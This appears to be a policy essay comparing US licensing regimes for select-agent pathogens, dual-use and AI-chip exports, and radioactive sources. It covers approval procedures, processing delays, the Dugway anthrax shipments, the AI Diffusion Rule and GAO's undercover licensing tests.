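A university that wants to study plague first submits an application listing the agents, the rooms, the work and everyone who will have access. It also appoints a responsible official, who answers for the laboratory's compliance. Under current federal regulations (eCFR), a university that loses this official must tell the government immediately, and may keep its agents only if it appoints a successor whom the government has cleared.

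The FBI then makes a security risk assessment of each person, an electronic check of records. It looks mainly for people in the classes that Congress barred in 2001, such as unlawful drug users, anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, and most citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. The 2002 law also lets the government refuse people whom it reasonably suspects of links to terrorism or of working for a foreign power. A clearance lasts three years. The check doesn't assess scientific skill and involves little judgment of character, and few people fail it. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, the latest available, the program granted 4,210 approvals that year and denied 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully and six had convictions. Four people appealed, all unsuccessfully.

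Inspectors visit the site before the program decides whether to approve it. Once the university meets every requirement, it receives a certificate for the agents and work it described, valid for at most three years. Approval can take years. The program reviewed 15 new applications in 2024, three of which had arrived that year. It approved seven, including one from 2019, and two from 2022 were still waiting at the end of the year. The annual report does not explain the delays, so it is unclear whether officials or applicants caused them.

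The university must also get approval before it adds a room, takes on another agent or changes the purpose of its work. The program approved 960 such amendments in 2024, about four for every registered institution, and more than half of them modified work it had already approved. A few experiments, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate permission because of what they could produce. The program received two requests for restricted experiments in 2024, both to produce botulinum toxin by genetic engineering, and approved both.

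Transfers need approval too, and the recipient must be registered for the agent. The program approved 231 transfers in 2024, half as many as in 2015. The laboratories later canceled 47 of the 2024 transfers.

Plague is also one of the "Tier 1" agents, those with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties. The program originally applied the same controls to every agent. In 2009 a federal advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk, because uniform rules made it hard to study the less dangerous agents. In July 2010 President Obama ordered the list divided by risk. The order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, cites concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. A federal panel then chose 13 agents for Tier 1.

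The Justice Department had concluded that the spores in the 2001 letters probably came from a federal laboratory, so the Tier 1 rules concentrate on insiders. Institutions must judge whether each person is suitable before granting access, continue to assess them afterward, and hold yearly briefings on how to spot suspicious behavior. The employer therefore judges character, which the FBI's records check does not cover. Institutions also need an alarm system and three physical barriers around the agents. In 2024, 119 institutions, just over half of those registered, had approval for Tier 1 agents.

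### What needs no approval

The regime also contains several general permissions. Anyone may ask the program to exclude a weakened strain of an agent or a less potent form of a toxin. If the program agrees, it posts the decision on its website, and others may then work with the same strain without registering, provided they do not restore its virulence. One laboratory's application can thus produce a general license. The program received one new request in 2024, for a strain of African swine fever virus, and refused it.

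The rules also do not cover small quantities of listed toxins. A quantity limit makes sense for a toxin, which cannot reproduce, but would mean little for a bacterium that a scientist can grow from a single cell. According to the Federal Register, a rule that took effect in January 2025 changed some of the limits and removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people, from the list. CDC-supervised institutions had registered to hold these three agents more often than any others, so the number of registered institutions may have fallen since the 2024 count.

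Hospital and veterinary laboratories may identify a dangerous agent without registering first, because a technician cannot know in advance that a blood sample contains plague. The laboratory must then notify the program and either destroy the sample, send it to a registered institution or register. The program received 1,484 reports of agents identified in 2024, and unregistered laboratories sent roughly a quarter of them.

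Some gaps are harder to defend. The rules do not cover a select agent in its natural environment until someone extracts it. Casadevall and Relman, two scientists whose criticisms Morse discusses, argue that people with some microbiological training can isolate many of the listed agents from nature, so the controls may create a false sense of security. They accept that the controls are valuable for smallpox, which no longer circulates. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the list covers synthetic copies of a virus's whole genome but not shorter dangerous sequences. Some institutions also hold select agents without knowing it. WorkTraining's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* describes a CDC proposal to collect more information about these discoveries, after select agents had turned up at unregistered facilities at least 100 times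 since 2003.

### The program's record

| Federal Select Agent Program, 2024 | |
|---|---|
| **Registered institutions at year's end** | 230 |
| **People approved for access at year's end** | 8,902 |
| **Inspections** | 196 |
| **Reported thefts** | 0 |
| **Reported losses** | 9 |
| **Reported releases** | 273 |
| **Registrations suspended or revoked** | 0 |

The number of registered institutions has fallen from 291 in 2015. The Federal Select Agent Program carries out almost as many inspections as there are institutions, so it monitors them much more closely than the DEA monitors doctors. The program issued all its inspection reports within its target of 30 business days in 2024, but only 88 percent in 2025, when its parent departments went without funding for 43 days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

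One institution later found its missing material, and the other eight reported losses were record-keeping errors, such as samples that staff had used up without updating the inventory. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, such as a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal, and none of those in 2024 caused illness. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterward. Most of the people exposed were therefore working under the general permission for diagnosis, often before anyone knew what was in the sample. Removing that permission would not protect them, because a laboratory cannot refuse a sample on the basis of a pathogen that nobody has identified yet.

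The program also reports that, since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illness among the public. This record is reassuring about accidents, but it is weaker evidence that the approvals prevent terrorism, because attacks with these agents were already very rare before 2003. Morse, who works at the CDC and helped design the 1996 rules, concedes that their effect on would-be terrorists is hard to measure.

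### Anthrax and Ebola research before and after the laws

Many scientists expected the rules to drive researchers away. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2010) by examining the literature on anthrax and Ebola published before and after 2002. Their comparison was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes infections but is not a select agent.

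In the two regulated fields, scientists published more papers each year, new authors entered, and more institutions took part. Work did not become concentrated in a few laboratories, even though each newcomer needed approval. But authors also left the regulated fields faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

The most striking change was the fall in papers per million dollars of US research funding. Morse gives the figures, and the last column shows how many times more each paper cost after 2002.

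| | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthrax** | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| **Ebola** | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| ***Klebsiella* (unregulated)** | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarize this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. Part of the increase had other causes than the laws, since papers on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. If the regulated fields would otherwise have followed the same trend, the additional increase was by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

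Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. The comparison with *Klebsiella* accounts for trends across microbiology but not for changes that affected only biodefense, such as the large increase in government funding after the anthrax letters, just as the new rules came in. Some of that money may have gone to new buildings and to scientists who had yet to publish. Some may also have gone to different kinds of research, such as testing a vaccine in monkeys, which can cost a great deal and yield one paper. Morse points out that the study did not account for such a shift, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and of animal experiments under high containment.

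Researchers' accounts suggest that at least some of the increase came from the rules. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said that some scientists reported that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that grants were paying for guards, walls and security cameras. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant also quotes Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, who needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff were waiting six to nine months even for access to the level below. The Army adds its own requirements to the program's, so delays elsewhere were probably shorter. Morse cites surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had used research money for required security upgrades.

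Casman also said that the laws had inhibited work with foreign scientists, but her team's data are mixed. Joint papers by American and foreign authors increased for Ebola. They declined only for anthrax studies that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, even though the strict controls are on the live bacteria. In a later survey, 93.4 percent of the researchers surveyed said the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the system.

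### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that a laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax by mistake. Nobody became infected, but the laboratory had sent the bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories around the world over 12 years, according to the Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017).

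Dugway had irradiated the spores to kill them while keeping them useful for research, a process called inactivation. Dead anthrax is not a select agent, so Dugway did not seek approval for each transfer as it would have for live bacteria, and the recipients did not need to be registered or have their staff cleared. In effect, a general permission for harmless material covered the shipments, and it depended on Dugway's own finding that the material was harmless. Even perfect enforcement of the rules on live anthrax could have missed the error, because nobody involved thought those rules applied.

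GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that the total number of incomplete inactivations between 2003 and 2015 was unknown, partly because the program did not ask laboratories to identify them on its reporting forms. The CDC published a 90-day internal review of its half of the program in October 2015, according to its *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*.

The program then tightened the exclusion for inactivated agents. Since January 2017, a laboratory can treat an inactivated agent as unregulated only if it has used a procedure shown to work and then tested the material for any surviving agent. The scientist in charge must sign a certificate, and a copy must go with any shipment. The program still doesn't approve each shipment of inactivated material, but the sender must now produce evidence that the exclusion applies, which an inspector can check later.

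### The program's independence

The 2017 GAO report also criticized the program's place within the CDC and the USDA. Both have their own laboratories that work with select agents, so each was regulating part of itself. GAO found that the program had never assessed the risks of this arrangement. It also had not formally determined which laboratory activities were the most dangerous, so its inspectors might not have been focusing on the greatest risks. These are serious criticisms, but the conflict of interest does not explain what happened at Dugway, which belonged to the Army, not to either regulator.

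In Great Britain, an independent health and safety agency oversees laboratories that handle pathogens. Both Britain and Canada regulate all potentially hazardous pathogens, mainly out of concern for safety rather than terrorism. Morse notes that Germany passed no new biosecurity law after 2001. It relied on older safety laws, including one from 1900 that requires scientists to have certain qualifications and a state license to work with dangerous pathogens. Germany therefore checked scientists' competence, which the American records check does not cover.

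GAO made 11 recommendations, and both departments agreed with them. In December 2017 the program adopted a procedure under which the USDA leads inspections of CDC laboratories and the CDC leads inspections of USDA laboratories. The two agencies had already agreed on this division, but GAO wanted their compliance checked. An outside review in March 2019 made eight more recommendations, which led the program to change the USDA's reporting lines and document how it makes decisions. By September 2020 the program was scheduling inspections by risk, using scores based on an institution's size, its agents and its past violations.

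GAO has closed all 11 recommendations as implemented. GAO had asked the program to assess and manage the conflict of interest, but had not asked for the program to move to a separate agency. The CDC and the USDA still run the program.

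## Export licenses for dual-use goods and AI chips

Dual-use goods are products, software and technical know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, encryption software and computer chips. Most exports from the United States need no license, whereas US drug and pathogen laws prohibit nearly all handling and then authorize named parties. The government requires an export license only for certain combinations of goods, destination, customer and purpose.

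### When an export needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a control list that describes sensitive goods by their technical performance. The list includes pressure gauges good enough for a uranium enrichment plant. An exporter first checks whether its gauge fits the description and, if unsure, can ask BIS, which is supposed to answer within 14 days. The exporter then looks up the destination. A listed gauge can go to Germany without a license but needs one for Pakistan.

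Whether an export needs a license can also depend on the customer or the purpose. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that it considers a security risk, and an exporter generally needs a license to ship controlled goods to a listed party, even one in Germany. BIS added 142 parties to the list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Even an ordinary gauge that is on no control list needs a license if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it in a nuclear weapons program. BIS can also notify a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that particular exports need a license. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export.

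The exporter makes these checks itself. If it concludes that it needs no license, BIS does not review the sale, and a mistaken or dishonest answer may go unnoticed for years. The Army laboratory at Dugway shipped live anthrax under a similar arrangement, in which the sender decided whether the strict rules applied.

### One application through the government

A company that wants to sell its gauges to a factory in Pakistan files an application naming the goods, the factory, everyone else involved in the sale and the intended use. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the agency has nine days to check the paperwork and either decide the case or refer it to other departments. BIS considers the goods, their intended use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence about them. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each review any application. Energy concentrates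 on goods with nuclear uses, such as these gauges.

The departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give its legal basis, and one that sends no reasoned recommendation in time counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees. A dispute that uses all the time allowed at every step reaches the President on day 90.

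| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| **BIS checks and refers the application** | 9 | 9 |
| **Departments make recommendations** | 30 | 39 |
| **Chair of the Operating Committee decides** | 14 | 53 |
| **A department may appeal** | 5 | 58 |
| **Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes** | 11 | 69 |
| **A department may appeal** | 5 | 74 |
| **Export Administration Review Board votes** | 11 | 85 |
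| **A department may appeal to the President** | 5 | 90 |

The time limit for reviewing a license application pauses, for example, while the applicant answers questions, US officials check the factory in person, or the State Department seeks a promise from the foreign government about how the buyer will use the goods.

If BIS intends to refuse a license, it must notify the company, explain why and say what changes, if any, would make it reconsider. The company has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the company then has 45 days to appeal. If BIS approves, the license covers only the goods, use and parties described in the application. A false statement in the application makes the license void from the start, and BIS can revoke any license without notice.

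If the 90-day deadline for a license decision passes, an American exporter still cannot ship without a license, even after a year. In England, by contrast, a homeowner may start building a larger extension if the planning authority does not decide within 42 days. BIS calls the 90-day limit statutory, but in the U.S. Code Congress states only that it is "the sense of Congress" that licensing should follow the 1995 executive order that set the timetable.

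### General licenses for exports

BIS also publishes general licenses, which it calls license exceptions. Each one covers a category of exports, such as low-value shipments or equipment that will return after a trade show. Most require no contact with BIS beforehand, but a few require notice. One of these, for certain less powerful AI chips going to China, comes close to an individual review with a short deadline. The National Law Review explains that the exporter notifies BIS, and the government then has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a license.

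The United Kingdom publishes the goods, destinations and conditions for each open general export licence, and an exporter must register online before using one. Nobody examines the exporter's case at that point, so registration places little burden on exporters, but it gives officials a list of companies to audit. Officials later check registered exporters' records and can stop a careless company from using the licence.

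The European Union has eight general export authorizations. The broadest covers most listed dual-use goods sent to a few close partners, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Others cover narrower cases, such as sharing technology within a corporate group. An exporter generally reports its first use of an authorization to its national authority, either beforehand or within 30 days, depending on the country. The authority can bar an exporter it has reason to distrust from using it.

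Governments can also drop a license requirement. BIS eased its defense-related requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom in 2024. In the first three months of 2025, applications for those two countries fell by about 50 percent from a year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025).

### Validated end users

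Under the validated end user program, a foreign company applies once, and several US departments examine its business and security. If they approve, BIS lists the company in its regulations, along with the goods it may receive. Any American supplier can then ship those goods to the company without a license (Holland & Knight, 2024). The program excludes goods that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons. It can save considerable paperwork when a company buys from many suppliers.

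A withdrawal is equally broad because it applies to all the suppliers at once. In December 2024 BIS removed three entities in China from the program. In September 2025 it revoked the authorizations of Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories there, which had been receiving American chipmaking equipment without individual licenses. BIS calls that arrangement a "loophole" and says it now controls the factories' capacity and technology through licenses. The government had validated these companies itself, so the main change was in what it wanted to control. Approving a recipient once gives the government little control over how much equipment the recipient later buys.

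### How long licenses take

BIS handled 37,943 license applications in fiscal year 2023, in an average of 38 days each, and refused 2 percent, according to Marine Link. It approved 85 percent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The remaining 13 percent were neither approved nor refused; BIS returns applications that turn out not to need a license or that the applicant fails to complete. In calendar year 2025, it processed about 30,500 applications, in an average of 62 days each.

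Nearly all of the official increase from 38 days to 62 came before the Trump administration took office, as the average was already 60 days in 2024. In a July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), critics of the administration's export policy cite the full increase and accuse the agency of having slowed licensing "to a trickle". BIS says it kept to roughly the same average in 2025 despite a 43-day government shutdown.

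The official average review time counts only applications that BIS has decided, so it can stay steady while the backlog grows. Exporters' reports suggest that this happened. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 technology exporters in early 2026. More than half reported average reviews of over 180 days, and only 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day limit. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications that had been pending for one to two years. Most companies in the council's survey said that comparable applications used to take one to three months.

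These waits are probably not typical of all exporters. About two-thirds of the companies in the CSIS survey make or supply semiconductors, 77 percent count China as a primary market, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to respond. The median wait was 210 days for companies selling mainly to China and 135 days for the others, though the second group had only seven companies. Chip licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom were also slow, averaging 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data reported by Transport Topics.

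The delays have two main explanations, which call for different remedies. One is a shortage of staff. The letter to BIS puts the Commerce Department's losses at about 20 percent, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) also mentions heavy turnover. The other is that leaders are holding applications back. Several companies told CSIS that their China applications had passed every review and were waiting for policy guidance from the top of BIS, a delay that hiring more licensing officers would not fix.

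Some of the slowdown is deliberate. BIS says it has stopped "rubber-stamping" applications. It granted 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 during the Biden administration. Exporters to Australia and the United Kingdom now need to file fewer applications, so the fall of about 20 percent in processed applications since 2023 is weaker evidence of paralysis than critics suggest. Removing easy cases can also raise the average processing time.

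Britain made 10,921 decisions on individual licences in 2025, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. In early 2026 it completed 66 percent of the applications in its newer licensing system within 20 working days and 92 percent within 60. The comparison is rough because the British figures include military goods and the two countries export different goods to different destinations. Still, open general licences help keep routine exports out of the British queue.

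### The AI Diffusion Rule

AI chips matter for export control because developers need very large numbers of them to train a frontier model. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to other countries of concern. BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). The strictest controls apply to chips that have a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they have enough computing power per unit of chip area.

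These controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from certain countries. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which addressed large numbers of chips going almost anywhere. It required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. It also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced models, unless the developer had published them. The rule placed no new limits on using a model over the internet, which the government took up separately in June 2026.

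The rule divided the world into three groups. The most favored group consisted of the United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, remained under the existing strict controls. The rest fell in between, including some European Union members, such as Poland.

The table shows the main routes to advanced chips outside the embargoed group. The White House estimated that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The other chip numbers are based on the same ratio.

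| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Review beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exception for favored countries** | Companies both located and based in the favored group | None | None; the buyer certified that it would follow the rules |
| **Exception for small orders** | Buyers outside the embargoed group | About 1,700 chips per buyer each year | None; the buyer certified its total |
| **Individual license** | Buyers in the middle group | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, shared by all such buyers | Each application |
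| **National validated end user** | Data-center companies based outside the embargoed group | About 40,000 chips per company in each country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027 | The company, once |
| **Universal validated end user** | Data-center companies based in the favored group | At most 25 percent of the company's AI computing power outside the favored group, and 7 percent in any one country there | The company, once |

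A universal validated end user could build data centers in most of the world under a single approval, after giving BIS 180 days' notice of each new site. If it was based in the United States, it also had to keep at least half its computing power there. A third exception, for companies that make or store chips, protected the supply chain.

The limits were meant to push large buyers toward validation. By 2027, one nationally validated company could have had more than six times as many chips in a country as all the unvalidated buyers there combined, but it had to accept detailed security requirements in return. BIS set the national limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States suitable security assurances.

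This mixture made sense under Biber and Ruhl's scheme, which calls for an intermediate form here because shipments of the same chip are much alike but can do great harm in large numbers. The rule let small orders through under published conditions and reserved individual review for large ones. Its main weakness was that the limits depended on BIS's forecasts of how large training clusters would be three years ahead. BIS also gave every country in the middle group the same basic allocation, whatever the country's size.

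### Individual deals after May 2025

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, as a Morrison Foerster update records. Industry and several allied governments had protested, and BIS's annual report later called the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have "suffocated the global AI industry". But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes confusion during that time over which parts still applied.

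Without the rule, the government dealt with many of the largest sales one at a time. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip, which companies had been selling to China without a license. In August President Trump said Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licenses. Richard Epstein had warned that officials would demand something in exchange for permits, and this deal was an unusually open example.

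The United States also made technology agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where exports of advanced chips already required licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to one named company in each country, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. BIS says the agreements impose strong security conditions. A named buyer can negotiate terms that suit its own data centers, but other companies cannot tell from the deal what they would have to do to get the same treatment.

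US export policy toward China changed again in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse exports to China of the Nvidia H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, and of comparable chips. BIS now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets published conditions. The sale must not cause delays for American customers, and shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

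An exporter that meets those conditions qualifies only for an individual review, and BIS may still deny the application. A general license would let the exporter ship without that review. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the license requirement for model weights. It kept the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over chips made abroad with American technology. BIS published the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the BIS (2026) press release.

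The new rule extends the license requirement for advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

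The larger change is that exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, about 760 advanced chips by the White House's ratio, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between them. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore lawfully rent them in a Malaysian data center.

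A data center that starts renting out this much computing power after buying its chips also needs a license, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat.

| Destination | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **China and Macau** | License required; case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips, presumption of refusal for stronger ones |
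| **Other countries of concern, including the Emirates and Saudi Arabia** | License required |
| **Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil** | License required, except for American companies if the exporter reports the sale |
| **Close allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom** | Generally no license, unless the customer or the use requires one |

### Predictable categories or case-by-case control

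Licensing delays are one argument for published categories. More than half of the exporters in the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of delays, and some had stopped pursuing certain sales. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application, which small companies can rarely afford. The losses are self-reported, so the survey can't show how many sales the companies would have made without the delays. But with a published limit, every company at least gets the same information at the same time. BIS gave this reason for publishing three years of chip limits in the Diffusion Rule, and the export control statute calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".

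Categories also let officials concentrate on the few sales that matter most. The 1,700-chip exception would have kept universities and small companies out of the license queue, while BIS would still have learned who was buying from notices and certificates.

Supporters of case-by-case control reply that the risk depends on the customer, and that category-based rules don't distinguish honest buyers from front companies. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. At the time, an exporter needed no license to send such servers to Malaysia or Singapore unless it knew of a forbidden customer or use. A license requirement would have given BIS a chance to ask who the buyers were. CSIS criticizes the delays but also considers careful review of sensitive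 exports necessary for national security.

The value of that chance depends on how officials use it. BIS relies on information from applicants, and smugglers give false information. In fiscal year 2025, it made only 54 checks on foreign parties before shipment, compared with 1,786 afterward. Most individual reviews therefore rely on documents, and much of the verification happens after the goods arrive. BIS could make the same post-shipment checks under a general license if exporters had to report their sales.

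Case-by-case control also lets a government change policy quickly, which may be useful because chips and relations with China change from year to year. But American export rules can change almost as fast. The export control statute exempts them from the usual requirement to consult the public first, and BIS will accept comments on the November 2026 rule until January 2027, two months after it took effect. The Diffusion Rule set limits for companies through 2027, but the next administration abandoned it after four months.

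## Radioactive sources: general and specific licenses under one law

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues both kinds of permission under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and calls them general and specific licenses. It regulates the small radioactive sources that hospitals use to treat cancer and that industry uses to measure materials or find flaws in welds. Most come in sealed metal capsules no larger than a fingernail. A strong source can permanently injure someone who handles it without shielding, and a terrorist could make a dirty bomb by using ordinary explosives to scatter its contents.

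The NRC lets a state with an adequate program take over most licensing within its borders. Forty states, called "Agreement States," now regulate about 20,000 licensees, and the NRC oversees about 2,700 active specific licenses, according to a proposed rule from the NRC (2026).

### Reviewing the device instead of the user

A company that lowers radioactive sources into oil wells to study the rock needs a specific license. It submits details of its premises, staff and safety procedures for officials to review. The application fee was $4,800 in 2023, plus an annual fee, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

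A factory that wants a radioactive gauge to check the thickness of its products can often buy one without applying for a specific license. In 1959 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued a general license for devices that detect, measure or control properties such as thickness, and for devices that produce ionized air or light, such as self-luminous exit signs. The license is open to companies, institutions, government agencies and individuals acting in the course of their business. The NRC's *General License Uses of Nuclear Materials* lists several other general licenses, including those for luminous safety devices in aircraft and for certain laboratory tests.

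Officials review generally licensed devices before any user buys one. The distributor needs a specific license, which the regulator grants only if it finds the device's safety features and instructions adequate. The NRC's *Requirements for Certain Generally Licensed Industrial Devices Containing Byproduct Material* (2000) describes the usual design as a sealed source inside a shielded housing, which people with no radiation training can operate. The regulator therefore doesn't have to judge each user's training. Users must keep the labels on, follow the instructions, dispose of the device properly, and report any damage or transfer. They must also have some devices tested for leaks.

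Officials therefore approve one product for many users, whereas validated end-user status covers many shipments to one recipient. This is reasonable when the devices are similar and low-risk and the danger depends mostly on their design, which is when Biber and Ruhl recommend a general license. For products with the weakest sources, such as smoke detectors, the distributor needs a license but the user does not.

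However, the approval is based on how the device behaves when it is in its housing and the user follows the instructions. It offers little protection once a company has forgotten that the gauge contains a radioactive source and sends it away with the scrap.

### Devices melted in steel mills

In 2000, about 40,000 general licensees had some 600,000 devices under the 1959 license. The NRC did not regularly contact or inspect these users because each device posed a relatively small risk. Some users did not know what the license required, and steel mills accidentally melted some devices, which contaminated the mill, the steel and the waste with radioactive material. Known exposures had generally stayed within the legal limits for the public, so most of the damage was to property, but the NRC thought much larger exposures were possible.

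Distributors sent regulators quarterly reports naming their customers. But a customer that later moved or changed its name did not have to tell the NRC, and the rules did not explicitly require it to answer the agency's questions. Companies also lost track of their devices. Many devices needed no routine testing, so nobody had a regular reason to think about the license, and employees who knew about it didn't always tell their successors. Some companies kept old gauges in storage to avoid paying for disposal, which made it more likely that someone would forget them or throw them away.

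The general license had thus created tens of thousands of licensees whom the regulator seldom dealt with after the sale. The NRC had kept its oversight light because a device poses little risk in normal use. But a lost device can do far more harm, and light oversight made losses more likely.

### Registration for the riskier devices

In 1995 the NRC and the Agreement States set up a working group on lost devices, and its recommendations led to two rules. The first, in force from October 1999, required users to answer the NRC's requests for information. The second, in force from February 2001, set out annual registration with a fee.

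The NRC sends the user a form already filled in from its database. The user checks the details against the labels on its devices, corrects any errors and returns the form. The NRC expected to charge $440 to $450 a year for each location, regardless of the number of devices there. Before this fee, general licensees paid nothing for their oversight, and holders of specific licenses funded the general license program through their own annual fees.

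Registration does not delay a purchase, since a new user may receive a device first and hear from the NRC after the distributor's next quarterly report. The requirement applied to only about 4,300 of the NRC's general licensees, roughly one in ten, whose devices could do the most harm if lost. It did not cover exit signs. Some Agreement States had already gone further, and a few required specific licenses for devices that the NRC licensed generally.

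The NRC began requiring all general licensees for these devices to put a named person in charge of compliance and to report changes of address. They could also no longer keep an unused device for more than two years, unless they were holding it for future use and checked their inventory every quarter. These rules addressed the specific ways companies had lost devices, and they cost much less than reviewing 40,000 users individually. But they still depended on a company knowing that it had a licensed device. If the NRC's database lists an old address, the company may never receive the form that would remind it.

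### Three undercover tests

Under specific licensing, the regulator knows who its licensees are, provided that they are who they claim to be. GAO, the congressional audit agency, has tested this three times with invented companies. The tests use the International Atomic Energy Agency's five categories, which rank quantities of radioactive material by danger. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that can cause permanent injury, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times.

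| Test | Attempts | Successes | What stopped the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2007** | Two license applications | One license; two suppliers then agreed to sell on an altered copy | The prospect of a site visit |
| **2016** | Three license applications | One license; two suppliers then agreed to sell, one of them on an altered copy | Close questioning and site visits |
| **2022** | Orders using forged licenses | Two deliveries | A seller's call to the state regulator |

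*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes the first test. The NRC had recently given its examiners a list of 12 checks, such as searching for the applicant online and asking the state whether the company was registered there. Examiners could skip the checks if they saw no reason for suspicion. The NRC examiner asked the investigators to correct their application and to promise to return the equipment to the company's office between jobs. They promised, although the company had no office, and the license arrived about four weeks after they applied. In the other case, an Agreement State examiner said she would visit, so the investigators withdrew their application.

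According to GAO's *Nuclear Security*, the NRC stopped issuing specific licenses on June 1, 2007. Eleven days later, it issued interim guidance that generally required a site visit or face-to-face meeting before it licensed anyone new.

For the second test, GAO rented empty premises and deliberately did nothing to make them look like a business. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes three visits by regulators. One regulator asked for business documents and tried to confirm the made-up work history of the company's safety officer. Another refused to issue a license until the site was ready to operate. In the third, an Agreement State official accepted the company's promises about what it would build and whom it would hire, and handed over the license at the end of the visit.

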